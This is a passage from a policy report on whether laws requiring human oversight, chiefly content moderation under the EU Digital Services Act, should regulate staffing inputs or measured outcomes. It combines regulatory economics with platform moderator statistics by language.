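# Regulating human oversight by its inputs or by its outcomes

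## What a rule on human oversight can regulate

Human oversight means people reviewing, correcting or stopping the decisions of an automated system or a large operation. Several laws now require it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law governing online platforms, requires it when users complain about a removed post. The EU's AI Act requires it for AI systems in sensitive uses that it classes as high-risk.

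A requirement that people check decisions leaves open how well they must check them. Lawmakers can settle that by regulating the inputs, namely the number of reviewers, the languages they read, their training and the time they have for each case. They can also regulate the outcomes, namely how fast reviewers decide, how often they are wrong and how much harm they fail to catch. Regulators of hospitals, nuclear plants and airlines have long experience with such rules. Much of the recent evidence comes from content moderation, which is a platform's work of finding, judging and acting on posts that break the law or its own rules. Platforms moderate enormous numbers of posts, and EU law obliges them to publish figures.

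### How platforms moderate content

Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which the British communications regulator wrote after two years of discussions with six companies, describes the usual steps in moderating a post. Software first compares the new post with databases of known prohibited material and blocks any match. Everything else goes live, typically within seconds. Classifiers, programs that estimate whether a post breaks a rule, then flag suspicious posts, and users report others. The software removes some flagged posts by itself. The rest join a queue for human reviewers, who usually cannot clear it at once, so an algorithm sorts it by likely harm or expected audience. People whose posts are removed can typically appeal. Reviewers therefore see only what a classifier or a user has flagged, and a harmful post can stay up until somebody reaches it.

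Software has since taken over more of the decisions, at least at the largest companies. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), writing from inside Meta in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, report that automated systems decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires human review, and that people now measure quality by sampling those decisions. Platforms still handle a very large number of appeals. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, cites the European Commission's count that users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. So a "reviewer" may decide flagged cases, hear appeals or grade a sample of the software's decisions, and a rule about reviewers has a different effect in each case.

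The example from here on is an imaginary platform whose classifiers and users flag 200,000 posts a day in six languages. It has 500 reviewers on duty each day, each with six hours of reviewing time. That gives them 180,000 minutes in total, or 54 seconds a post if they review everything. At two minutes a post they would get through 90,000, and the platform would have to let software decide the other 110,000 or leave them waiting. The time available per post can also vary by language. If 4,000 of the posts are in Hungarian and only five reviewers read Hungarian, those five have 27 seconds a post.

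### From staff to harm

In the example, the chain begins with the inputs, which are the 500 reviewers and their languages, time and training. The process is how the platform picks cases for them and how they judge those cases, including the order of the queue, the information on the screen and the written standard they apply. The outputs are their decisions and how fast they make them. The outcomes are the wrong removals, the missed violations and the harm to people who saw posts that should have been removed.

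Health care has long used a similar division, named after the physician Avedis Donabedian. AHRQ's *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US government's health care quality agency, divides measures into structure, process and outcome. The ratio of providers to patients measures structure, the share of people with diabetes whose blood sugar a provider tested and controlled measures process, and deaths from surgery measure outcome. Donabedian's model has no separate category for outputs, but one is worth adding for oversight because decisions are easy to count but hard to grade. A platform's log records when a reviewer pressed "remove", but somebody has to look at the post again to find out whether the reviewer was right.

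Three measures of outcomes recur in this field. Precision is the share of removed items that actually broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the platform removed. Prevalence is the share of content that breaks the rules, or the share of views that go to such content.

The DSA uses the looser word "accuracy". Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue for reading it as precision and recall, partly because violations are rare and a system that removed nothing would be right about nearly every post. They also tie the two kinds of error to different rights: a wrongful removal interferes with freedom of expression, while a missed violation leaves, for instance, discriminatory content in front of the people it targets. A single accuracy figure can hide whom the errors harm. Prevalence is closer to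 what users experience, but it also depends on what people choose to post, which reviewers don't control.

### Four kinds of rule

An input rule fixes the resources a firm gives to oversight, such as two minutes of review for every flagged post. An output rule concerns what reviewers visibly produce, such as a decision within 24 hours, whether or not the decision is right. An outcome rule sets a level for measured results, such as the share of wrong decisions. Lawmakers can also regulate the process in between, for example by forbidding a platform to let software alone decide an appeal.

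A management-based rule requires a firm to plan, set targets, measure its own performance and make corrections, but does not fix the resources it uses or the result it must reach. The term comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), in which Coglianese and Lazer observe that regulators can intervene while an organisation is planning, while it is acting or after it has produced results. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. Rules on the acting stage specify technologies or steps, and rules on the results stage specify effects on society that the firm must achieve or avoid, which Coglianese and Lazer call "social outputs" and this report calls outcomes.

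Their clearest case is food safety. Inspectors in American meat plants used to rely on sight and smell, which are poor ways to detect microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require each meat and poultry plant to identify where in its process contamination could arise, choose the points at which it could control the hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record what it did when a reading exceeded the limit. The department did not dictate the limits, but it kept the right to inspect the plan and records and take its own samples.

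On the imaginary platform, such a rule would require managers to find out that Hungarian posts get half the average review time, decide what error rate they will accept for those posts, measure the actual rate, and act if it is too high. They might hire Hungarian readers, improve the classifier, or reorder the queue. Coglianese and Lazer see this approach as attractive because the firm knows more than the regulator about its risks and how to control them, but they point out that nobody agrees exactly on what good management is.

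*Charting a Way Forward* (Bickert, 2020), a white paper by Facebook's head of content policy at the time, compared rules that require certain systems and procedures with rules that set performance targets. One example of a target was a ceiling on the prevalence of violating content, which platforms would have to make reasonable efforts to stay under. A platform that exceeded it could face closer oversight, then an improvement plan, and fines if it failed repeatedly. Facebook generally favoured rules on systems and procedures. A regulated company has an interest in the option that leaves it the most discretion, but the paper's warnings about targets can still be judged on their merits.

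### Disclosure, general duties and fixed minimums

Two rules on the same link can differ greatly in strength. A law might require the imaginary platform to publish how many of its reviewers read Hungarian, to have adequate Hungarian staff, or to have at least twenty Hungarian reviewers. News reports and company statements could call any of these a "staffing requirement". A platform with five Hungarian reviewers can comply with the first rule by reporting that number, but it breaks the rule of twenty and may or may not have adequate staff.

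The DSA relies mainly on disclosure and general duties. In the Council of the European Union's text of the act, the heaviest obligations fall on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Each year, these platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights. They must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit. Like most smaller platforms, they must tell users why they restrict their posts and let users complain free of charge for at least six months. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the answers to those complaints. Every six months, very large platforms must also publish a report on their moderation that covers the staff assigned to each official EU language and the qualifications and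 training of those staff. None of these articles sets a minimum number of reviewers.

A law can combine any strength with any kind. The two middle columns of the table below come from the DSA. The examples in the last column are invented, because the act sets no fixed figures there.

| Link | Duty to disclose | General duty | Fixed minimum or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Moderators for each official language (Article 42) | "Adequate resources" for managing systemic risks (Article 41) | Two minutes for each flagged post |
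| Outputs | Median time to act on a notice of illegal content (Article 15) | "Timely" decisions on notices (Article 16) | A decision within 24 hours |
| Outcomes | Indicators of accuracy and error (Articles 15 and 42) | "Effective" measures against systemic risks (Article 35) | Prevalence below a set share of views |

Disclosure under the DSA now covers nearly the whole chain from inputs to outcomes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides a common template. Very large platforms report their number of moderators in full-time equivalents, and they may count a moderator for a language only if that person has at least level B2, roughly upper-intermediate, on the common European scale. They also report the median hours they took to act on notices, the number of complaints that led them to reverse a decision, and the accuracy, precision and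 recall of their automated removals. The template includes a text field for a measure of users' exposure to illegal or rule-breaking content, such as its share of all views. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the first reports in this format appeared in February 2026.

A platform can satisfy such a reporting duty even if its figures are very bad. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares the reports and finds near-perfect scores at most platforms, whereas YouTube reported a recall close to zero for user content. Both extremes are hard to interpret because the template specifies the metrics but leaves each platform to choose and describe how it calculates them. In many cases, the platforms did breach the duty to break the scores down by language.

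Publication may still change conduct. Coglianese and Lazer class disclosure rules as a basic form of management-based regulation when the rules are meant to make managers notice and care about their firm's effects on society. But a published error rate of 5% can be judged a pass or a failure only once somebody has set an acceptable rate. Agarwal and colleagues point to this gap in the DSA, which requires platforms to disclose an accuracy figure but not to declare a target beforehand. Such a target is an error budget, the largest share of wrong decisions that an organisation commits to in advance.

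A general duty contains a standard, but somebody has to work out what it means. The platform first decides whether its Hungarian staffing is adequate, then an auditor forms an opinion, and perhaps years later a regulator or a court disagrees with both. A fixed minimum of twenty staff avoids that dispute because an inspector can count them. But the lawmaker has to choose the number, probably knowing less about the queue than the platform does, and the number stays in force when the classifier improves or the volume of posts doubles.

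### Complying at one link and failing at the next

If the law required the imaginary platform to employ 700 reviewers instead of 500, the platform could hire 200 people who read only English, and the Hungarian queue would be just as long. A rule requiring two minutes per post would regulate the reviewing more directly, but reviewers could still spend the two minutes and then confirm whatever the classifier had suggested. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one should not, and extra time alone may not prevent it.

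The easiest way to meet a 24-hour deadline for deciding 200,000 posts is to remove them all, which deletes every innocent post along with every violation. Bickert described a milder version of this problem, in which a company that must publish its average response time lets the quality of review slip to lower that average.

Outcome rules come closest to what the public cares about, but they depend on measurements that the platform usually makes itself. A platform could lower its reported prevalence of hate speech by defining hate speech more narrowly, while users kept seeing the same posts. Bickert's paper also describes this risk.

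Input rules can also require more than a platform needs. A platform with an excellent Hungarian classifier might get good results with very few Hungarian reviewers, and a minimum of twenty would make it pay for people it hardly needs. Ofcom notes that companies may see diminishing returns from extra moderators, because a well-sorted queue puts the worst posts first and each additional person works on less harmful material. That may not hold for a language with five reviewers and 4,000 posts a day.

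The question for lawmakers is therefore which link to fix, when a platform can comply at each one while the next one fails.

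## When regulators can rely on outcomes and when they cannot

Regulatory theory usually recommends that the regulator set the required outcome and let the firm decide how to achieve it. Scholars call such a rule a performance standard, and their common example is a limit on exhaust emissions. A carmaker can meet the limit by changing the fuel mixture, building a lighter car or adding a pollution control device, whichever costs least. American presidents of both parties have favoured such standards, as the legal scholar Cary Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*.

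### Why outcome rules appeal

An outcome rule, like a management-based rule, uses what firms know about their own operations. That knowledge matters because a method that works cheaply at one firm may work badly at another. If the law let the imaginary platform get at most 2% of its removals wrong, managers could choose the cheapest way to stay within the limit and switch when a cheaper one appeared. If the law instead required twenty Hungarian reviewers, managers would have no reason to look for a cheaper method. Coglianese and Lazer say that mandating methods also tends to require too much of some firms and too little of others.

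Outcome rules partly share that last problem, because a uniform limit makes firms with very different costs reach the same level. Their flexibility can also exist in name only. If only one classifier on the market could meet a limit, the rule would in effect order platforms to buy it. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, such a standard has no advantage over a direct order.

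Small firms may not want the freedom to choose how to meet a goal. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a review for the British government, reports concerns that smaller firms do too much or too little when the law gives them only a goal, and that an industry of compliance consultants develops around them. With precise rules, a firm at least knows in advance what it must do.

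### Engines that passed the test

The case for outcome rules assumes, as Coglianese states explicitly, that the results firms achieve are close to the results the law demands. Diesel engine makers have twice violated this assumption.

In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency tested truck engines in a laboratory at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, then averaged the emissions. The engines passed, but according to the agency, after some time on the open road their computers switched to a setting that improved performance and increased pollution. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides. The manufacturers denied installing illegal "defeat devices" but settled for $83 million.

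Volkswagen later did much the same with cars. Its software apparently recognised the laboratory equipment, and on the road the engines emitted more than 40 times the permitted level. This went on for nearly seven years, until a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

If a platform knows which posts an auditor will use to grade its decisions, it could send those posts to its best reviewers and leave the ordinary queue as it was. Outsiders can avoid this problem by drawing a sample, without notice, from decisions the platform has already made.

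A firm can defeat the purpose of a standard without cheating. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese uses "teaching to the test" for cases where a firm meets the letter of a standard in whatever way suits it best. He uses "tunnel vision" for cases where regulators set one goal and firms meet it at the expense of another. When American regulators required child-resistant medicine containers, adults also struggled to open them, and many left the bottles open. Early air bag tests used a dummy the size of an average man, and air bags that passed the tests killed some children and smaller adults in minor accidents.

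An error limit averaged over all languages would repeat the air bag mistake. Hungarian posts make up only 2% of the imaginary platform's queue, so reviewers could get half of them wrong and add one percentage point to the overall error rate.

Coglianese picked these cases because they went wrong, so they can't show how often outcome rules fail or whether another kind of rule would have done better in the same circumstances. The evidence in favor of outcome rules is no stronger. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) finds that the reasons for preferring them remain largely theoretical.

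### How alike the firms are and how well government can measure

For Coglianese and Lazer, the choice of rule depends on what government can find out at a reasonable cost. Regulators have to pay for the information that either kind of rule requires. If that information were free, they could write perfect technical instructions for every firm or set a perfect limit on results, and it wouldn't matter which.

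Whether an outcome rule is practical depends on how much it costs to measure results. The government can prescribe a method only if firms have similar operations and their technology is fairly stable. Otherwise, the method will suit only some firms or will soon be out of date. Coglianese and Lazer call rules that prescribe methods "technology-based", and headcounts and minimum review times are examples. Their two conditions, the cost of measurement and the similarity of firms, give four combinations.

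| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms differ or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Technology-based or performance-based rule | Performance-based rule |
| **Results costly to measure** | Technology-based rule | Management-based rule |

Regulators can sometimes calculate an outcome from its inputs instead of measuring it directly. For example, they can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, because chemistry fixes the relation between the two. A staffing minimum could likewise replace an outcome rule if the number of reviewers predicted the error rate, but nothing comparable to chemistry ties the number of reviewers to good decisions.

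Large platforms include shops, video services and social networks, and their software changes quickly, so a single headcount requirement would suit them poorly. Whether outcomes can be measured is harder to place in the table, because it depends on the type of error. An auditor can check for wrongful removals by regrading a sample of the platform's logged removals. Missed violations are harder to find because most are among posts that nobody flagged, so an auditor would have to search a huge amount of innocent material. Under the framework, an outcome rule therefore suits wrongful removals, and a management-based rule perhaps suits missed violations.

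In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) reject fixed barriers for AI in general as unrealistic and argue for management-based rules. Their main reason, as given in the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), is that AI varies too much for prescriptive rules.

Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that a firm subject to management-based rules may write a good plan and not carry it out. Massachusetts, for example, requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the law does not require the companies to follow it. A platform under a similar rule could document in detail that it has too few staff who read Hungarian without hiring any more.

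### When staffing is worth checking as well as results

Even a well-measured result depends partly on luck. A war can sharply raise prevalence, and an uneventful year can keep it low even at a careless platform. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when it helps to look at something besides the result.

In the model, a principal hires an agent, who chooses an effort *a* that the principal cannot see. The result *x* depends on effort and chance. The principal may also observe a signal *y*, such as a supervisor's report, and let the agent's pay depend on both. Holmstrom proved that using *y* can make both of them better off if and only if it carries information about effort that *x* does not already contain. The signal is worthless when the joint probability density of *x* and *y* splits into two factors:

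*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*; *a*)

Effort then appears only in the factor that contains *x* alone, so anyone who knows the result learns nothing more about effort from the signal. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the owner can tell which part failed, the pay should be higher when the repairman had no control over that part.

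As a hypothetical example, suppose careful platforms exceed a limit on prevalence in 10% of quarters and careless ones in 40%, so an excess is four times as likely at a careless platform. Suppose also that inspectors find too few reviewers at 20% of careful platforms and 80% of careless ones, and that staffing is unrelated to prevalence among equally careful platforms. The two findings together are then 16 times as likely at a careless platform. A regulator who considers both can therefore be more lenient with platforms that were unlucky and stricter with those that were negligent.

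The theorem gives only limited support to staffing rules. It assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect and use, and it shows only that the signal's value is positive, which could mean tiny. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb show that the gain from a more precise measure falls towards zero as the incentive problem weakens, so the extra information may be worth little at a platform that already has strong commercial reasons to moderate well. Holmstrom suggests saving money by checking effort only after a bad result or by checking at random.

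Holmstrom warns that an informative signal may not help if the contract can take only a simple form, such as a fixed step, and a legal minimum with a set penalty looks a lot like one. His theorem therefore better supports letting a regulator consider staffing as evidence than writing a number of reviewers into law.

### Speed against accuracy

Reviewers have to be both fast and accurate, and speed is much easier to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when an agent divides effort between tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. Its main example is a school that pays teachers by test scores, whose teachers then do less to encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

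For two tasks, of which only the first is measurable, their formula for the best reward is positive or negative according to the sign of

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

For content moderation, *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on speed and *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on accuracy. The *C* terms describe how the cost of effort rises, and their ratio is the amount of effort on accuracy that each extra unit of effort on speed displaces. If a unit of effort is worth 1 on speed and 3 on accuracy, and each unit spent on speed displaces half a unit on accuracy, the result is 1 − (3 × 0.5) = −0.5. Any reward for speed then does more harm than good, even though speed is valuable.

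Holmstrom and Milgrom use the idea to explain why commercial building contracts often reward timely completion while home remodelling contracts rarely do, although delays can make a homeowner miserable. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, whereas a homeowner who paid for speed might get a quick, shoddy kitchen. Similarly, a law that sets a 24-hour deadline for moderation but has no measure of accuracy might lead to quick, inaccurate decisions.

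The argument depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. Software that brings up the relevant context at once could make reviewers both faster and more accurate. The ratio would then be negative, and pressure for speed would be less of a worry. The model also assumes that people do some of the unmeasured work without being rewarded for it. Removing a deadline will not make reviewers care about accuracy if they don't care about it at all.

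Regulators could also measure accuracy, or relax the pressure for speed. Platforms could assign routine posts, where speed is easy to reward, to one team and difficult posts to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that employers restrict what workers may do when their performance is hard to assess. They were writing about salespeople's outside business, but a minimum of two minutes per post follows similar logic because it removes the gain from rushing.

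### Rules that an authority can afford to enforce

Economists usually prefer to tax a harmful activity, yet governments often ban or cap it. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue that this is because bans and caps can be cheaper to enforce. For example, an inspector enforcing a special tax on Sunday alcohol sales has to find out whether a shop recorded them as Saturday sales. With a ban on Sunday sales, the inspector only has to drive past, and any neighbour can report an open shop.

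In their model, an enforcer gains *A* from proving a violation. Proving it in court costs *c* under either rule, but discovering that someone has evaded the tax costs a further *K*. The enforcer will therefore pursue tax evaders only if *A* is greater than *K* + *c*, but will enforce a ban if *A* is greater than *c*. When *A* is between those two levels, only the ban is enforced, even if the tax would work better with proper enforcement.

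Error limits and headcounts differ in much the same way. Suppose that proving a case against the imaginary platform costs €2 million, that grading enough of its decisions in six languages costs another €5 million, and that the authority is willing to spend €4 million. It could use payroll records to enforce a minimum number of reviewers, but it would not enforce an error limit, because that would cost €7 million. Reviewers could also report a staff shortage, whereas few of them could prove the platform's error rate.

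Firms find ways around crude rules. When Mexico restricted its banks' borrowing abroad, the banks borrowed through swap contracts. A platform might similarly count customer service staff as moderators to meet a staffing minimum. More basically, a crude rule has to be better than no rule. In the model it is, because the unregulated industry does more harm than good. A staffing minimum is better than no rule only if extra reviewers improve decisions, and research on hospitals and nursing homes can help show whether they do.

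Enforcement also requires an expected penalty larger than the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose understaffing saves the platform €50 million, the authority has a 10% chance of catching it, and the largest fine the law allows is €300 million. The expected fine is 0.1 × 300 = €30 million, so a platform that cares only about money expects to gain €20 million by understaffing. To remove that gain, the authority would have to catch at least one offender in six, or the law would have to allow a fine of at least €500 million.

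Holmstrom notes that even very rare checks can be enough if penalties are high enough and the signal is precise. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented American research group, similarly advises agencies to consider large penalties where evasion is likely. A cap on fines limits this option, and slow detection weakens deterrence further. If the €50 million is a yearly saving and the authority needs seven years to discover the problem, the platform saves €350 million. That is more than the largest fine, so the platform gains even if discovery is certain.

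Mistaken fines also weaken deterrence. If a fully staffed platform still has a 4% chance of the same fine through bad luck, complying lowers the risk by only six percentage points, which reduces the platform's expected fine by €18 million. With a headcount check that caught 60% of understaffed platforms and never fined fully staffed ones, complying would reduce the expected fine by €180 million. The check would deter understaffing very well, but it would deter bad decisions only to the extent that understaffing causes them.

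### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are rare and very serious, such as a decision to leave up a live video of a killing. A clean record is weak evidence that they won't happen. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no miss in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a formula to surgeons who have seen no adverse events in a sample of more than 30 patients. Dividing 3 by the number of patients gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate. After 300 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 1%.

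Showing that a platform's miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 randomly chosen cases with no misses. At two minutes each, grading them would take 1,000 hours. The auditor would need another 30,000 cases for each language it wanted to certify separately, which is more than the entire Hungarian queue receives in a week.

Platforms that meet the standard would often fail such a test. A platform with a true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted level, would average 1.5 misses in 30,000 cases and have only about a 22% chance of having none. The auditor's graders would also need an error rate below 1 in 10,000, which is hard to achieve when the posts are disputed.

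Regulators of dangerous industries know this problem well. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) summarises a workshop where officials and researchers discussed disasters that nobody can measure and that firms must predict with models. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", where a firm may read its own models too favourably. Some participants preferred to watch for early signs of trouble, such as the number of times a nuclear plant shuts down in a year. A shutdown isn't dangerous in itself, but frequent ones suggest something is wrong. A growing backlog of Hungarian posts might be a similar warning sign on a platform.

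Workshop participants also heard that fixed designs might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology works well. But nobody may know how much safety a fixed design provides, and the design can hide that uncertainty. Decker recalls that the presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant blamed regulation for producing "rule-following automatons". Input rules aren't necessarily effective against rare failures just because outcome rules can't detect them.

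### Conditions that favour each kind of rule

An outcome rule works best on frequent errors that outsiders can sample without warning the platform first. Wrongful content removals come closest to meeting these conditions, since each one leaves a record. The rule also has to limit missed violations, or the platform can comply by removing almost nothing. The likely fine has to exceed what the platform saves by moderating badly.

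Input rules make more sense when results are rare, slow to appear or too expensive to grade. They also need firms similar enough for one minimum to suit them all, and good evidence that the required resource improves decisions. I would put the most weight on that evidence, since an authority can enforce a useless minimum as easily as a useful one.

Deadlines and other output rules are safest where faster decisions are almost as accurate as slower ones, as with exact copies of material that reviewers have already judged illegal. In other cases, somebody has to measure accuracy as well as speed.

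Under Coglianese and Lazer's framework, management-based rules are the remaining option when platforms differ widely, their tools keep changing and outsiders can't measure the results cheaply. These rules require an authority that can recognise when a platform's plan has no substance and compel the platform to carry out a good one.

All of these conditions can occur on the same platform. Removals of English posts may be easy to sample, while threats in Hungarian that moderators missed may be almost impossible to count. A law can use different rules for different parts of the work. Coglianese and colleagues note that American railway regulation already does this, requiring passenger cars to meet a performance standard for surviving crashes and inspectors to follow a prescribed protocol.

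## Moderator numbers and language coverage under the Digital Services Act

The EU requires very large platforms to disclose their moderation staffing rather than meet a minimum number. Under Article 42(2) of the DSA, they must report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, including the people who handle notices of illegal content and those who handle users' complaints. They must also describe these moderators' qualifications and training, and the support they receive.

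The first reports date from 2023, and regulators are still working on the quality of the figures. The European Commission met platforms and national authorities on 2 December 2026 to discuss inconsistencies in the reporting, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

### The reported numbers

*Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024), by the Danish government's Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, collects the figures that eight social networks published in spring 2024. The table shows some of them. Facebook and Instagram share moderators, so their owner, Meta, has a single column.

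| Language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube | Snapchat | Pinterest | LinkedIn | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 2,334 | 17,507 | 1,148 | 365 | 1,152 | 1,570 |
| German | 223 | 837 | 352 | 73 | 17 | 23 | 61 |
| Italian | 164 | 439 | 229 | 14 | 3 | 23 | 1 |
| Polish | 66 | 201 | 353 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 24 | 47 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Danish | 6 | 27 | 18 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
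| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Official languages covered (of 24) | 24 | 22 | 22 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 7 |

Only Meta had moderators for every official EU language, and it had just one for Maltese. Coverage was generally thinner in northern and eastern Europe than in the west and south, and it also differed between neighbouring countries. Facebook had one Danish-speaking moderator for every 733,000 users in Denmark and one Swedish-speaking moderator for every 171,000 users in Sweden. TikTok had one Danish-speaking moderator for every 52,000 users in Denmark.

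The first reports in the Commission's common template, which cover the second half of 2025, contain stranger figures. *Disarranged Harmonization*, the comparison of platforms' reports that also found YouTube's near-zero recall, lists several. YouTube put 6,024 moderators in a "language-agnostic" group without explaining what they do. X reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total. Meta reported that all its moderators were proficient in English, though only 4% worked exclusively in it. Meta's figure for English in spring 2024 was 98, so it has probably changed how it counts.

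### Why the counts mislead

A platform can count a moderator who knows three languages once for each language. Suppose the five moderators who read Hungarian at the imaginary platform also read German and English. The platform can then report five moderators for each language, or 15 entries for five people. If managers assign all five to the German queue, the platform can still report five moderators for Hungarian, even though nobody reads the Hungarian posts. The Danish centre found that platforms did not disclose how many people they had counted more than once, or what share of the posts in each language anyone had moderated.

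Sharing moderators between services and between continents creates a similar problem. Meta reports the same team for Facebook and Instagram, so adding the two figures counts each moderator twice. *Disarranged Harmonization* notes that some of Meta's Spanish and Portuguese speakers also work on posts from outside the EU. It is unclear how much of their time goes to Spain and Portugal.

Knowing a language may not be enough to understand a post. A moderator at the template's B2 threshold can follow a newspaper argument but could easily miss a new slur or a threat in slang. Even native speakers may lack the local knowledge they need. According to Lien and Vishwanath's *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, a Facebook manager disclosed that most of the company's reviewers for Mandarin posts worked in Singapore, while much of the material came from Taiwan and Hong Kong.

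Many moderators work for contractors. NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, published in 2020, counted 15,000 people moderating Facebook and Instagram, the overwhelming majority employed by outside vendors. A vendor may be able to move people between clients or languages faster than a twice-yearly report can show. The same study put Twitter's moderators at about 1,500. X, formerly Twitter, reported 2,294 in its first DSA report in 2023, after widely reported mass dismissals. Twitter may have hired many moderators in between, or the two figures may cover different groups of workers.

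A falling headcount is even harder to interpret when software takes over the work. TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk in 2025 as it moved to moderation led by AI, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. Fully automated systems made 91% of the decisions that TikTok submitted to the DSA's public database in the second half of that year. Users are worse off only if the software makes worse decisions than the moderators it replaced, and the number of remaining staff doesn't show whether it does.

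The definition of a moderator will also matter more as the law covers more kinds of service. The Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large platforms in August 2026, as Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act*. Unpaid volunteers run Reddit's communities and remove many of the posts there, so a count of the company's staff would leave these volunteers out.

### Moderators compared with the volume of posts

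Whether twenty Hungarian-language moderators are too many or too few depends on how many Hungarian posts a platform has, and platforms do not have to publish the number of posts in each language. The DSA database does not provide these numbers either. It has a field for the language of the content, but platforms had filled it in for only about half of the records that *Automated Transparency* (2024) examined. Only Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com used the field.

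Tonneau and colleagues therefore estimated the volumes themselves in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025). For X, they used 375 million tweets, nearly all public posts from one day in September 2022. For YouTube, they used a random sample of about 26,000 videos. They took moderator counts for YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn from reports published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, and averaged them. They entered zero when a platform listed no figure for an official EU language.

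Software then identified the language of each item. Such software makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, so the researchers had native speakers label a sample and adjusted the software's confidence scores to match the labels. They also redrew their samples 1,000 times to see how much the estimates varied by chance. The comparison with English amounts to a ratio, where *M* is the number of moderators for a language and *V* is the volume of content in it:

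*R* = (*M* / *V*) ÷ (*M*_English / *V*_English)

A value of 1 means that a language has as many moderators per post as English. On X, Portuguese scored about 0.09, and Arabic and Spanish about 0.07. X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English, or one for every 37,000. At 7% of that level, it would have one moderator for about every 530,000 daily posts in Spanish. Moderators don't read all of these posts, since most are never sent for human review.

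On X, only German and Bulgarian had more moderators per tweet than English. A high ratio can mean little, though, since Bulgarian's rested on roughly one moderator and a small number of tweets. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian for 78 times as much content. YouTube's moderators were spread more evenly across languages. Most EU languages there had more moderators per video than English, though Spanish and Portuguese did not. On average, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had 55% of the English ratio on YouTube and 7.5% on X.

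YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly all official EU languages, but X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had large gaps. The study combined each platform's user numbers per country with its list of languages to estimate how many EU users had no moderator for their national language. It found 16 million on X (14% of the platform's EU users), 8 million on LinkedIn (16%) and 7 million on Snapchat (7%). Some platforms offered menus in Greek, Czech or Romanian but had no dedicated moderator for that language.

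The figure for X probably overstates the number of people whose posts no moderator can read. In countries where an uncovered language is official, that language accounted for an average of 31% of tweets. People there also post a lot in other languages, including English, which X covers.

Moderator coverage in Spanish and Portuguese may also be better than it looks. The post volumes include Latin America, but Article 42(2) concerns moderation for the EU, so a platform could employ Spanish speakers to moderate posts from Mexico and leave them out of its report. An equal number of moderators per post is also not obviously the right goal, because a language in which users rarely post illegal content needs fewer. The researchers acknowledge that even 27 moderators per million English posts may be too few.

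### What the reported staff could achieve

A second study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), examines results rather than headcounts. It uses 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from the same day in 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful or not under Twitter's rules at the time. The researchers then simulated a moderation queue that ranked tweets by combining a classifier's hatefulness score with the attention each tweet had received in its first ten minutes. Moderators reviewed the highest-ranked tweets first.

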